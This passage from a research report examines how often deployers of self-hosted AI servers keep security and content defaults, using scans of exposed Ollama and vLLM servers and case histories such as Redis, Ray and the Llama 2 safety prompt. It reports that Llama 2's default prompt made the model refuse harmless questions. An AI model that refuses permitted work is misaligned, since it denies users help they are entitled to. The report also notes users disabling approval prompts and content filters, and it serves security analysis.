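Scans of exposed servers measure more directly whether one safeguard is in place, the requirement that strangers provide credentials. Two scans covered several tools. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to random samples of the services they had found, and counted a service as responsive if any of its functions answered. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, reports a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder. Intruder searched the public logs of website certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or contained the name of a popular tool, and examined about a million services.

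The table includes Flowise and Langflow, two programs for building agents by linking blocks on a screen. It shows the defaults in force around the time of the scans.

| Tool | Credentials required by default? | Answered without credentials, Hou and colleagues | Open, Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | No, and none available | 309 of 384 (80%) | 1,652 of over 5,200 (about 31%) |
| llama.cpp's server | No | 36 of 353 (10%) | |
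| vLLM | No | 10 of 362 (3%) | |
| Langflow | No | | 25 of over 300 (about 8%) |
| Flowise | Depends on the release | | 92 of over 2,650 (about 3%) |
| Jupyter | Yes | 53 of 379 (14%) | |
| Open WebUI | Yes | 2 of 381 (0.5%) | 24 of over 12,000 (0.2%) |

Langflow's releases in 2025 logged every visitor in as the administrator unless the deployer turned that off. Flowise originally required no sign-in unless the deployer set a username and password. Version 3, released in 2025, introduced user accounts. Marr doesn't say which releases Intruder found, so the Flowise figure mixes deployers who kept a default with deployers who changed one.

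The results for Ollama and Open WebUI are roughly what we would expect if deployers kept the default sign-in setting. Open WebUI asks the first user to create an administrator account, and a deployer who doesn't want sign-in has to choose that before anyone registers. Hou and colleagues were unsure whether a low response rate meant real protection or only a web page with no reachable functions behind it. Intruder, which used a different sample and looked specifically for missing authentication, also found well under 1% of Open WebUI servers open, so deployers seem to have kept the protective default.

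The other rows fit less well. vLLM's defaults are more permissive than Ollama's, since it accepts connections on every network and requires no key, yet only 3% of the vLLM sample answered. Chance can't explain such a low rate, because with a sample of 362 the true rate is between about 1.5% and 5%. vLLM probably has more professional deployers than Ollama, and they may be better at adding keys and proxies.

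A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that many of the machines weren't ordinary vLLM servers. Hou and colleagues recognised Ollama by text that the program sends, but recognised vLLM by web pages with "vLLM" in the title, although vLLM's server has no home page. They also connect vLLM with templated hosting, in which thousands of supposed services share a domain. On one such domain, 6,206 services ran behind two network addresses. They also recorded a successful response from a fine-tuning function in the vLLM group, although vLLM doesn't train models.

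The llama.cpp row has a similar problem, because Hou and colleagues also identified that program by page title. In an earlier count, the security company Trend Micro found 80 exposed llama.cpp servers, and 57 of them (71%) appeared to have no authentication. The program's default was the same in both counts, so the difference between 71% and 10% most likely comes from how the researchers found and tested the servers.

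A response from a Jupyter notebook doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders can use it. Jupyter notebooks require a key by default, yet 14% of the sample responded without one. The only function that responded was the one that returns the program's version number, which Jupyter gives to anyone. None of the functions for reading files or running code responded.

Langflow is harder to explain because its default was open, but about 92% of the servers Intruder found were not. The sampling method may have raised that share, because someone who has registered a name and obtained a certificate for a server has already done more configuration than most. Deployers also have an obvious reason to close a tool that stores passwords for other services. The sample included only about 300 servers, with no record of their releases, so we can't tell from it how many deployers had to change a setting.

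Scan results also depend on how authentication is defined. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that the company Mysterium VPN scanned 36,769 exposed AI services and found an "HTTP authentication gate" in front of only 2%. If that means the browser's built-in password prompt, as the term suggests, a service with its own sign-in page counts as unprotected, so the other 98% could include Open WebUI servers that require a password.

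There is better evidence about what deployers do with a protective default than about what they do with an open one. In two scans, deployers usually kept the sign-in when a tool shipped with one. For tools that ship without one, the share of open servers ranges from 3% to 80%, and the scans differ too much to show how many deployers corrected the default.

### One setting changed, one protection missing

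When an Ollama server is exposed, it is usually because the deployer or the container image overrode the local-only address and nobody added the protection the server then needed. Ollama has no built-in sign-in, so a deployer who wants one has to install a proxy or put the server on a private network.

*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a blog post by LeakIX, a company that scans for exposed services, describes how this typically happens. Someone tries to use the model from another computer, gets no response, opens the address and carries on. They notice the closed address because it blocks something they want to do, but nothing prompts them to think about the missing key. Similarly, developers in the study by Zine and colleagues set the options their programs needed to work properly.

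Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found over a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on a port other than the default. A port is the number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine. Some of these port numbers looked random and others were close to the default, and Censys suspects that the deployers were trying to hide their servers from strangers. If so, they changed two settings and still had no authentication. However, hosting companies' automatic installations may account for some of the unusual ports.

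Others may have believed they were protected. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide to securing Ollama, points out that Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. A deployer can therefore block Ollama's port in the firewall and still leave the container open to the internet. An outside scanner can't distinguish this deployer from one who never considered blocking the port.

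LeakIX's count of 12,269 open servers doesn't support its conclusion that nobody follows the advice to use a proxy. The count includes only servers without authentication, so it excludes every deployer who followed the advice. Estimating how many did would require knowing how many people run Ollama across a network and keep it closed, and a scan can't detect most of them.

The same gap makes it hard to say how often deployers change Ollama's address. LeakIX mentions millions of downloads, which is not the number of installations. If there were a million installations, the 12,269 open servers would be 1.2% of them. The share of deployers who changed the address must be higher, because home routers and office firewalls hide many machines that would otherwise accept outside connections. Still, the local-only default probably protects far more people than appear in a scan.

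The share of exposed servers that answer a stranger's prompt also varies widely between studies. Hou and colleagues got a response of some kind from 80% of their Ollama sample, but only 57% responded on the text-generation functions. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. Censys asked two questions about the model's prompt and purpose, and about 1,500 of 10,600 servers (14%) answered at least one. An open server can fail to reply because the model has to fit in memory and finish before the scanner stops waiting. A server that times out may still let anyone list, copy or delete its models.

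The evidence is weak for Marr's claim that open access is "trending upwards" from 18% in a Cisco study of September 2025 to 31% in Intruder's scan. The two companies drew different samples, and Censys measured 14% in the same month as Cisco.

Hou and colleagues' figures for individual functions need even more caution. Only 9 of the 384 Ollama servers in their study answered a request for the version number, while 109 responded to a test of the function for deleting a model. Hou and colleagues suggest that deployers had restricted the system-level functions. But Ollama has no setting for restricting them, and few people would hide a version number while leaving deletion open, so a fault in the test requests seems more likely.

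### How many exposed Ollama servers are there?

Published counts range from just over 1,000 to about 300,000. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) found over 25,000 in April 2026 by querying Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. A month later, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company Cyera about a flaw in Ollama, gave the figure of about 300,000. Cornelißen describes the most recent count, from a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026.

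| Source | Date | What the number counts | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Records in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days of scanning | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts visible on one day | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | The same, without probable decoys | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | Early 2026 | Servers open without authentication | 12,269 |
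| insecurestack | April 2026 | Records in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | November 2026 | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

The biggest difference is between counts from one day and counts over many months. SentinelLABS and Censys counted every host that appeared over 293 days, and 36% appeared only once. Some of these machines were probably online briefly, and some home computers may have been counted several times because their internet provider gave them new addresses. About 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the observations. That is close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys saw in a single day.

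Censys noticed that over half of the hosts in that daily count were on one of Amazon's networks, and that over 70% of the Amazon hosts ran 49 or more services each. No host at the German provider Hetzner ran more than 26. A machine that appears to run dozens of unrelated programs is often a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys therefore removed every host with over 45 services, which cut the daily count by about half, to 10,600. The cut-off is a judgement, so some decoys may remain and a few real servers may be missing.

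Honeypots may also have inflated the 80% in Hou and colleagues' sample, since these decoys are designed to answer requests from strangers. Hou and colleagues took their list from FOFA's index and checked some of the results by hand, but they do not describe removing decoys.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 seems too high to be the number of Ollama servers exposed at one time. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a Censys report that counted 267,915 servers for all kinds of AI software in July 2026. n8n, which automates office workflows, had the most, with 113,926. That was more than twice as many as OpenClaw, which came second. Ollama ranked lower still, so it must have had fewer than 57,000. Cyera's figure could be a total over many months or a count of index records. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments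 to Information Theft* repeated the figure and also claimed that Ollama listens on all networks by default, which is true only of the container image.

The Censys report also casts doubt on the late-March count of more than 500,000 OpenClaw gateways. The two counts can't both describe servers visible on a single day unless nine in ten of those gateways had gone offline by July.

Counts of exposed AI servers have generally been growing, and Censys's total for all AI software rose by 63% between October 2025 and July 2026. However, insecurestack's estimate that exposed Ollama servers multiplied by 22 in seven months, from 1,139 in a Cisco study of September 2025, is almost certainly wrong. insecurestack used the same Shodan query as Cisco and holds that improvements in Shodan's ability to recognise Ollama could explain only part of the rise. But Censys found 21,100 servers in the same month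 that Cisco found 1,139, so most of them already existed and Shodan had not yet recognised them.

The three counts of servers open at one time, with probable decoys removed or authentication tested, are much closer together, at 10,600, then 12,269, then 7,675. About ten thousand is a reasonable estimate for a given day, and the counts show no clear growth. They come from different scanners, so the fall to 7,675 may not be real.

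LeakIX and SentinelLABS also disagree about who runs these servers. LeakIX says they are cloud deployments, not hobbyists' machines on home networks, but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of its servers (4,097 of 12,269). SentinelLABS placed 56% of its hosts on telecom networks, including those of home internet providers, but the figure fell to 32% when it grouped the networks differently. Machines that were always online behaved more like cloud servers. A count over many months gives more weight to home computers that are only sometimes online than a one-day scan does, because the scan mostly finds servers that are always on.

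### Have the owners noticed?

A deployer may leave a setting unchanged by choice or through inattention. Rapid7's scan provides the best evidence on this, because it checked for signs that strangers had already used the servers. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can add a model to it, and the new model appears in the server's public list. Rapid7 found signs of use by strangers on 4,209 of 7,675 open servers, or 54.8%.

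According to Cornelißen, 3,091 servers listed models whose names looked like markers, some containing the server's own network address. Such a name suggests that an automated program was testing whether the server accepted commands. On 1,817 servers, a model had come from a bare network address instead of a normal model library. On 55, the list contained entries aimed at password files and other secrets. A server can appear in more than one of these counts. The entries don't prove that anyone obtained the files, and Rapid7 didn't know which versions of Ollama the servers ran.

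One of the weaker signs is a model named after a closed one, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. Rapid7 found such models on 1,190 servers, presumably small models under borrowed names. An owner might have chosen the name, because some applications work only if they find a model with the name they expect, and Ollama's documentation has suggested this workaround. But the markers alone appeared on 40% of the servers, and few owners would use those as names for their own models. A stranger can also delete an entry afterwards, so the true share could be higher than 54.8%.

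Some markers from June were still there in November. The owners of those servers either hadn't looked at their list of models for five months or hadn't recognised what they saw. That suggests inattention more than a considered decision to run an open server. A few of the machines could be honeypots, whose owners would leave such traces deliberately.

Many exposed servers are nevertheless in use. insecurestack contacted 254 servers in the European Union and found that between 8% and 12% had a model loaded at any time of day or night. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models on average. Neither result shows whether the owner or a stranger was using the model.

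Owners may also not know what an open server exposes. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of servers listed a model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account on that server, a stranger could use the account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many servers were signed in.

### What research on defaults adds

The pattern that Zine and colleagues found also appears outside AI. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu and colleagues (2015) studied the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of open-source server software. Depending on the program, most users had set only 6% to 17% of the options, and up to 54% had been set by almost no one. These programs had nothing to do with language models, so users probably concentrate on a few options because there are hundreds to choose from.

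That study describes what people set, but it can't show what they would have set under a different default. Experiments can test the effect of defaults directly. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants, comparing people who had to choose an option actively with people who got it unless they declined. On average, making an option the default raised its take-up by 0.68 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to an increase from half of people to three quarters. The effect varied a good deal between studies. Several found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to end up with the option.

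Defaults had a stronger effect in those studies when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Someone installing software could naturally see them either way. A deployer who sees no mention of a key may reasonably assume that the maintainers thought one was unnecessary.

Applying the 0.68 to serving software would still be a mistake. Most participants were individuals deciding on something like a purchase or a savings plan, and many could see that they had a choice. A deployer who starts vLLM with a single command never sees the setting for a key, which should strengthen the default's effect. But a company with security staff may review every setting, which should weaken the default's effect. The experiments also assigned the default, whereas deployers choose their own tools. People who pick Open WebUI may want a shared service with accounts, so some would have turned on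 a sign-in even if it had been off.

How often a safeguard gets in users' way probably matters as much as its default setting. Open WebUI's sign-in occasionally takes a user a few seconds, and nearly everyone keeps it. Claude Code's approval prompts interrupted people throughout the day, and many users turned them off. Ollama's local-only address doesn't inconvenience someone who works on one machine, but it prevents anyone else from using the model. The comparison is only suggestive because the products and their users differ, but this explanation fits the evidence better than a general rule that people never change defaults.

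A new default also reaches only deployers who install the release that contains it. LeakIX found about 1,000 Ollama servers still running versions with a serious flaw that the maintainers had fixed in release 0.1.34. Censys could read the version of 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and Hinton reports that 76% of those ran a release with at least one known critical flaw. People who leave a server exposed may be worse than average at upgrading, so these figures may not apply to deployers in general. But they suggest a safer default would reach many of the most exposed servers late, if at all.

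### How many private deployments check content?

No published study reports what share of private deployments run a guard model, a safety prompt or any other content safeguard. The scans can't measure this share, because they don't reach servers behind a firewall and because most content safeguards sit in front of the inference server.

Hou and colleagues list a risk of "sensitive content generation" for about 45% of their Ollama sample, but this figure doesn't seem to show how many deployers changed their settings. The researchers made only harmless requests, so the label apparently means that a stranger could send the server their own prompt, not that the server returned forbidden content.

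Marr comes closest to a direct observation, remarking that many of the open chatbots Intruder found were customer support assistants meant for a company's website. These had "sound guardrails", while others were general chatbots that offered anyone a wide choice of models. The difference makes sense, since a company has more to lose when its public assistant says something harmful than when an internal tool does. But Marr gives no counts and doesn't say whether the guardrails were separate checks, instructions to the model or the model's own refusals.

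Public code could provide a first estimate. Zine and colleagues recorded the names of the models that developers load, including 603 different names for vLLM. Someone could count the projects that name Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or another guard model. The count would miss checks that run in a gateway or are set up outside the Python code, and it might include projects that load a guard model only to test it. It would also describe popular open-source projects, while companies that serve models to their own staff and customers mostly keep their code private.

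## What happened when projects changed a safety default?

Three older projects, Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, once had the problem that Ollama and vLLM have now. They store or search data for other software, and they used to serve anyone who could reach them over a network. Their maintainers later tightened the defaults, and the maintainers of TorchServe and Ray, two programs for running AI models, have since done the same.

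| Software | Old default | New default | First stable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | All network connections, no password | Local connections only, until the deployer sets a password or chooses an address | 3.2.0, 2016 |
| MongoDB | All network connections in most installations, no sign-in | Local connections only, no sign-in | 3.6, 2017 |
| Elasticsearch | Local connections only, no sign-in | Sign-in and encryption on | 8.0, 2022 |
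| TorchServe | Local connections only, no sign-in available | Local connections only, token required | 0.11.1, 2024 |
| Ray | No sign-in | Token required when a program starts Ray on its own machine | 2.59, October 2026 |

### Redis

Of the five projects, only Redis has figures that come close to isolating the effect of the default. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, at first didn't regard the open default as a flaw. In a November 2015 blog post, he described Redis as designed to be "totally insecure if exposed to the outside world" and showed how a stranger could take over an exposed server. Attackers compromised many servers within days, and Sanfilippo later noticed that many of the attacks looked like variations on his example.

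Redis' *3 critical points about security* announced two changes for version 3.2. The first test release made the server listen only on the local address. The second test release added "protected mode", which applies when the deployer has neither set a password nor chosen an address. In this mode, Redis serves only programs on the same machine. Anyone connecting from elsewhere gets an error that explains the problem and how to configure the server properly, according to Redis, the company behind the database.

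Deployers see the error just as they are about to make the mistake, whereas Ollama gives no such warning to someone who opens its address. Redis deployers can still turn protected mode off instead of setting a password. The official container image turns it off by default because traffic from outside a container never looks local, so protected mode would refuse all of it.

Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) gives the best measure of the effect. About 75% of the Redis servers that Rapid7 could reach required a password, and 9% were in protected mode. Another 13% or so were open, giving strangers their version number and other details. Protected mode was therefore shielding about two in five of the roughly 22% that had no password. Some of the open servers may have been older than version 3.2, and the deployers of others may have turned the mode off. The scan also missed every server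 that listened only locally, so the two changes together probably protected more people than these figures indicate.

The company's own counts are less convincing. In 2020, Redis found over 8,000 open servers, compared with 9,916 about three years earlier by the same method, and credited protected mode with a drastic improvement. But the number fell by less than a fifth, and both counts came after version 3.2, so neither shows how many servers were open before the change. Shodan counted 17,443 in between, using a different method. Even a steady number of open servers would be progress if Redis use had grown a lot by 2020, but the counts don't include the total number of Redis servers.

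### MongoDB and Elasticsearch

MongoDB's maintainers had an early warning. Severalnines, a company that sells database management software, says researchers at Saarland University in Germany found around 40,000 open MongoDB servers about two years before the attacks that made the problem widely known. At the end of 2016, attackers began deleting data from open servers and leaving ransom notes. SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* reports that they hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks. By 9 January 2017, they had hit over a quarter of all MongoDB databases accessible from the internet, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017).

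MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) shows that a development release had the new default by May of that year. Ordinary users did not get it until version 3.6 at the end of the year, and the wave of attacks in ITPro's headline came between the two releases. In The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), the company's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, explained that deployers would now have to turn on network access explicitly.

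This was a smaller change than it sounds because, according to MongoDB, the official packages for the main Linux families had used the local address since version 2.6, released in 2014. Tens of thousands of servers were open anyway. Some deployers must have had older versions or installed the program another way, and others had presumably opened the address themselves. Nobody knows the proportions, so it is unclear how many of the victims version 3.6 would have protected.

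In July 2020, more than two years after version 3.6, an attacker found about 22,900 open MongoDB databases to hold to ransom. That is well below 40,000, but the new default may not be the reason. Many owners had lost their data or read about people who had, and the company's hosted service, which requires a sign-in, had become popular. Version 3.6 also still let anyone in without a password once a deployer opened the database to outside connections. Ollama today has the same combination of a local default address and no password, and its maintainers have declined to add a sign-in.

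Elasticsearch, a search engine for organisations' own data, started from that combination. It had listened only locally by default since 2015, but sign-in was available only in a paid edition. Elastic then went further, making the necessary features free from version 7.1, in 2019, and turning them on by default from version 8.0. According to Java Advent (2022), the change brought user accounts, permissions, and encryption both between the machines in a cluster and for outside requests.

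Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) justifies the new default by describing how unsecured trials become live systems, rather than by citing any one attack. People set up a trial on a local network with sample data and don't bother to secure it. The trial goes well, more people invest in it, and it becomes the live system without anyone revisiting the security settings. Requiring sign-in from the first day prevents this without relying on anyone to remember it. Elastic also automated most of the set-up, which matters because encryption certificates are tedious to arrange by hand.

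Some deployers had reason to object to the new default. In *Can we update to 8.0 without enabling securitys*, a question on Elastic's forum, one deployer wants to upgrade without the new security features because their whole system is already on a private network behind a password-protected proxy. Version 8 allowed that. The number of servers the new default protected is unknown.

### TorchServe and Ray

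TorchServe is a program from the developers of PyTorch for serving AI models. According to its older documentation, it accepted only local connections because it had no authentication of its own. Many deployers opened it to the internet anyway. In *Shelltorch Explained*, Katz, Lumelsky and Kaplan (2024) describe thousands of exposed TorchServe servers, including some at very large organisations, and critical flaws that their company, Oligo Security, reported to the maintainers in July 2023.

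A year later, PyTorch made a token compulsory by default in TorchServe 0.11.1. According to PyTorch's *Token Authorization API*, the server creates the tokens when it starts and writes them to a file, so the deployer doesn't have to invent one. The maintainers said they made the change to prevent unauthorised requests. The timing suggests that Oligo's report also contributed, but that is an inference. There is no count of exposed TorchServe servers from after the change. The change may also have had little time to take effect, because PyTorch's *TorchServe* now opens with a notice that the project is no longer actively maintained and will get no more security patches. Deployers who move to vLLM will find that the key is optional there.

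Ray took longer because Anyscale, the company behind it, disagreed that anything was wrong. Ray spreads a Python program across a group of machines, called a cluster, and vLLM can use it to run one large model on several servers. In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray, one of which let anyone who could reach a cluster run code on it. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) denied that the missing authentication was a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Anyscale argued that Ray's whole purpose is to run other people's code, so a stranger who submits a job gains nothing that Ray doesn't give every user. Deployers therefore have to keep strangers off the network. Anyscale also feared that a built-in sign-in would give people false confidence, but it conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a sign-in.

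The argument is sound for a cluster on a closed network, but it depends on deployers reading and following the manual, and many didn't. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that attackers had been using the open interface since late 2023 to steal secrets and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. A second campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025, may have begun in September 2024.

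Their figures for exposure are much shakier than their evidence of attacks. They put the number of exposed Ray servers at a few thousand in early 2024 and over 230,000 in late 2025. They acknowledge that some of the later ones were honeypots, and a caption in the same article calls the rise tenfold, which doesn't match those figures. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found just 315 in March 2024. Scanners may also have become better at recognising Ray, as they did with Ollama. The attacks show that the manual's warning failed to protect many deployers, but the counts are too unreliable to measure how fast the problem grew.

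Anyscale then moved in stages:

- In November 2025, Ray 2.52.0 introduced tokens. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called the feature "opt-out", but it was off until the deployer turned it on.
- In August 2026, Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, described tokens as still opt-in and urged people to use them. The US cybersecurity agency had just listed another Ray flaw as exploited, one that let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's own computer. Version 2.52.0 had fixed it, and a token would have stopped it too.
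- On 2 October 2026, Ray 2.59 turned tokens on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine.
- Ray 2.61 will extend them to every cluster.

At the end of November 2026, PyPI still listed 2.60.1 as the current version, so Ray's tokens were on by default for only some users. According to Ray, someone who starts the first machine of a larger cluster by hand gets protection only if a token already exists there. Otherwise the cluster runs unprotected and Ray logs a warning. Clusters that strangers can reach are probably more often of this kind than programs on a single laptop, so the release still to come matters most for them.

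The delay has a technical reason. On one machine, Ray can write a token to a file, and everything the same user runs will read it. In a larger cluster, every machine and every person who connects needs a copy of the same token, and existing installations don't have one. From 2.61, Ray will not let anyone start a cluster by hand without a token, and will reject any machine that lacks it. Ray's own launch tool will distribute the token automatically, but deployers who built their own set-up will have to distribute it themselves before they upgrade.

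Many users will be slow to get the new default. pepy.tech's *ray* page, which tracks downloads, shows that 2.56.1 was the most downloaded version in the quarter that ended around the release of 2.59, with 14% of the total. Version 2.58.0 had 5.3%. Downloads are only a rough guide to what people run, but projects that pin an older version will keep its default until somebody changes the pin.

Official records of software flaws have done little to settle the argument. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the US government's entry on the missing sign-in, is still labeled "disputed". A second entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), listed the switched-off tokens in 2.52.0 as a separate flaw. The registry withdrew it in December 2025 because it duplicated the older entry and because the default was not a flaw under Anyscale's own security model.

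### The image checker in Diffusers

Content safeguards have a different history. When Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Hugging Face's Diffusers library ran a safety checker on every picture by default. The checker uses a second model to turn the picture into a list of numbers, *e*, and compares it with 17 stored lists, *c*ₖ, each representing an unwanted concept. It flags the picture if, for any of them,

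*e* · *c*ₖ / (‖*e*‖ ‖*c*ₖ‖) > *t*ₖ,

where the left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and *t*ₖ is that concept's threshold. Three more concepts make the thresholds stricter when the picture matches one of them. The user gets a black image in place of a flagged one. The concepts are all sexual, so violent pictures pass.

Diffusers lets a developer load the model without the checker, but prints a warning that recommends keeping it in anything open to the public. Most hobbyists never saw that warning, because they used other programs. AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, probably the most popular way to run Stable Diffusion at home in its first year, had its own filter, which was off by default. ComfyUI, which later became popular with advanced users, doesn't include one in its core program. Like the watermark in Transformers, the safeguard was part of a library,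 not the model, so it disappeared when people ran the model with other software.

There are no figures on how many people kept the checker. The popularity of the other programs isn't a reliable way to estimate this, because they also offered more features and needed no programming, and many of their users may never have known that a checker existed. Hugging Face itself doesn't include a safety checker in its Diffusers code for Stable Diffusion XL, the larger model that followed in 2023.

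### Safety prompts in Llama 2 and Mistral

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with sample code that added a safety prompt to every conversation. The prompt told the model to be helpful and honest, to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and to explain why when a question made no sense. Users soon complained that the model was refusing harmless questions. About three weeks after the release, Meta removed the prompt from the default and kept it only as an example, saying that overly broad instructions to be cautious could cause such refusals. Removing the prompt did not change the refusal behavior that Meta had trained into the model.

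Meta had reported that false refusals were rare, at about 0.05%. *Llama We Doing This Again*, a commentary on the release, quotes this figure and expresses doubt that any system could identify most unsafe requests with so few mistakes. But the figure covers ordinary helpful requests. It doesn't show how the model handled harmless questions that sounded dangerous, where a cautious prompt is most likely to cause false refusals.

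By then other people had copied the prompt. One widely shared template for a repackaged version of the model contained the full prompt until a user, clayp, proposed removing it in *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template*. Transformers had its own switch for adding the prompt to Llama conversations. Meta could change its own code but not the copies, so some deployers will have kept using the prompt without choosing it, while others never used Meta's code and never had the prompt. The number of deployers in each group is unknown.

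When the French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it recommended a short safety prompt asking for careful and respectful answers, but left deployers to decide whether to add it. On Mistral's hosted service, developers could turn the prompt on with a setting that was off by default.

Mistral also measured how such prompts affected its model. With Mistral's prompt, the model declined all 175 harmful questions in the company's test. On MT-Bench, which grades general conversation out of 10, the model scored 6.84 with no prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Llama 2's. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.07, so the drops weren't due to chance. Mistral ran these tests itself, on its own model, and Llama 2 may have reacted differently to a prompt written for it. Even so, the results support the complaint that Meta's wording made a model less useful, and they suggest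 that a shorter prompt could get a model to decline harmful questions with less loss of quality. Mistral didn't publish how many customers used the setting.

### Who wants the safeguard?

All five access defaults became stricter, mostly after attackers had harmed the people running the software. The content defaults either became looser or were off from the start, and in Meta's case the pressure came from users whose requests the model had refused. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation.

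The owner of an open database could lose the data, so owners who understand the risk usually want it closed. Sanfilippo and Anyscale both eventually added protection they had considered unnecessary, and the deployer who objected to Elasticsearch's sign-in had a password elsewhere. A content filter on a home computer, by contrast, restricts the person who controls it. If someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate is harmed, and the filter is only an obstacle to the user. Some people also want to remove it for respectable reasons, such as drawing nudes or writing crime fiction.

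Marr's remark about customer support assistants suggests that companies running public chatbots have their own reasons to keep a filter. If vLLM or Ollama enabled a content check by default, many businesses might well leave it on, particularly where nobody had thought about the question, while hobbyists who disliked it would remove it within a day. This forecast is based on incentives and a few anecdotes.

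## Why do maintainers leave safeguards off?

In October 2023, Ollama's users began asking for a built-in sign-in, and several wrote code for one. The maintainers turned it down, even though a sign-in protects the person running the software and the older projects all eventually added some protection of that kind.

### Ollama and the missing sign-in

LeakIX lists the main requests on GitHub, where the project keeps its code and discussions. It is arguing for a change, but its list is specific enough to follow. On GitHub, an issue is a question or request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.

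| Date | Item | What it asked for or offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Issue 849 | A way to secure the server with a key | Advice to use the web proxy nginx |
| November 2023 | Issue 1053 | A password or key check | Closed, after more than 25 comments |
| September 2024 | Pull request 6223 | Working code for a password check | Declined |
| January 2025 | Issue 8536 | A key check | Closed |
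| February 2025 | Pull requests 5415, 8321 and 9131 | More code for authentication | Stalled or declined |

(GitHub numbers these items in order, so 5415 must be older than 6223. The last date is probably when something last happened to it.)

Jeff Morgan, one of Ollama's two founders, declined the code in September 2024 and suggested handling sign-in "with a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being". By December he was giving a more settled reason, which was that deployers' sign-in arrangements differ, so the project concentrates on an interface that can be placed behind any proxy. A colleague said more bluntly in January 2025, "ollama is an LLM inference engine. Other functionality is added by external projects."

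The position was the same in late November 2026. Ollama's documentation states that the local server needs no authentication, while the company's own cloud service requires a key. The local server also ignores any key it receives. Some applications written for Anthropic's service expect a key, so Ollama tells people to enter a dummy value, which it labels "required but ignored". Someone who missed that comment and entered a real secret could easily believe that it protected the server.

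### The case for leaving it to others

Ollama's maintainers specialise in running models, whereas nginx's developers have dealt with hostile web traffic for two decades. A sign-in that a project writes for itself is also new code, which can have its own flaws. For example, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the cloud security company Wiz found that one part of the LiteLLM gateway could accept an arbitrary token as valid. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public servers. A second flaw was in another safeguard, the feature that lets deployers write their own content checks. Anyone who had got past the sign-in could use it to take full control of the machine.

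The same research raises a problem with the advice to use a proxy. LiteLLM is the sort of program people put in front of an inference server, and nearly one in ten of the roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways that Wiz scanned accepted a default key or required none.

Ollama's maintainers are also right that sign-in systems vary. One company's staff sign in through Microsoft, another company issues a certificate to every machine, and a hobbyist just wants a password. If the maintainers add one method, people will ask for another. Llama Stack, since renamed OGX, avoids this problem by using the deployer's own sign-in system. Its *Add support for Bearer (api_key) Authentication* assumes that a deployment will typically have one already, so the server passes each caller's credentials to an address the deployer has chosen, and the system there accepts or rejects them. This works well for a company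 but doesn't help the hobbyist, who has no such system and needs only a single key.

Another argument for leaving safeguards off is that maintainers don't know who will use the software or for what. This is a weak reason to leave access controls off, since hardly anyone wants strangers using their server. It is a much stronger reason to leave content filters off. An answer about lethal doses may be routine for a poison control centre and dangerous on a website for teenagers, but the inference server receives the same request in both cases.

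Another reason is that weak safeguards can create false confidence. A deployer who knows that a server has no authentication may put it on a private network, but one who trusts weak authentication may not. Anyscale made this argument about Ray, and the gaps in vLLM's API key protection show that the worry is reasonable. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, found one of these gaps still open in release 0.33.0.

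But a built-in check can cover almost everything. Once the deployer sets up authentication, LocalAI, a comparable open-source server, requires it for the whole web interface, apart from a short list of exceptions. A new function in LocalAI should therefore start out protected, whereas one in vLLM may start out open. If the deployer doesn't set up authentication, LocalAI restricts nobody either. The false-confidence argument therefore supports building the check properly rather than omitting it.

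### Who adds the missing part?

Dividing the work between an inference server and a proxy makes sense only if deployers install the proxy and turn on its sign-in. LeakIX's scan can't show how often they do, but there are other reasons to doubt that most will.

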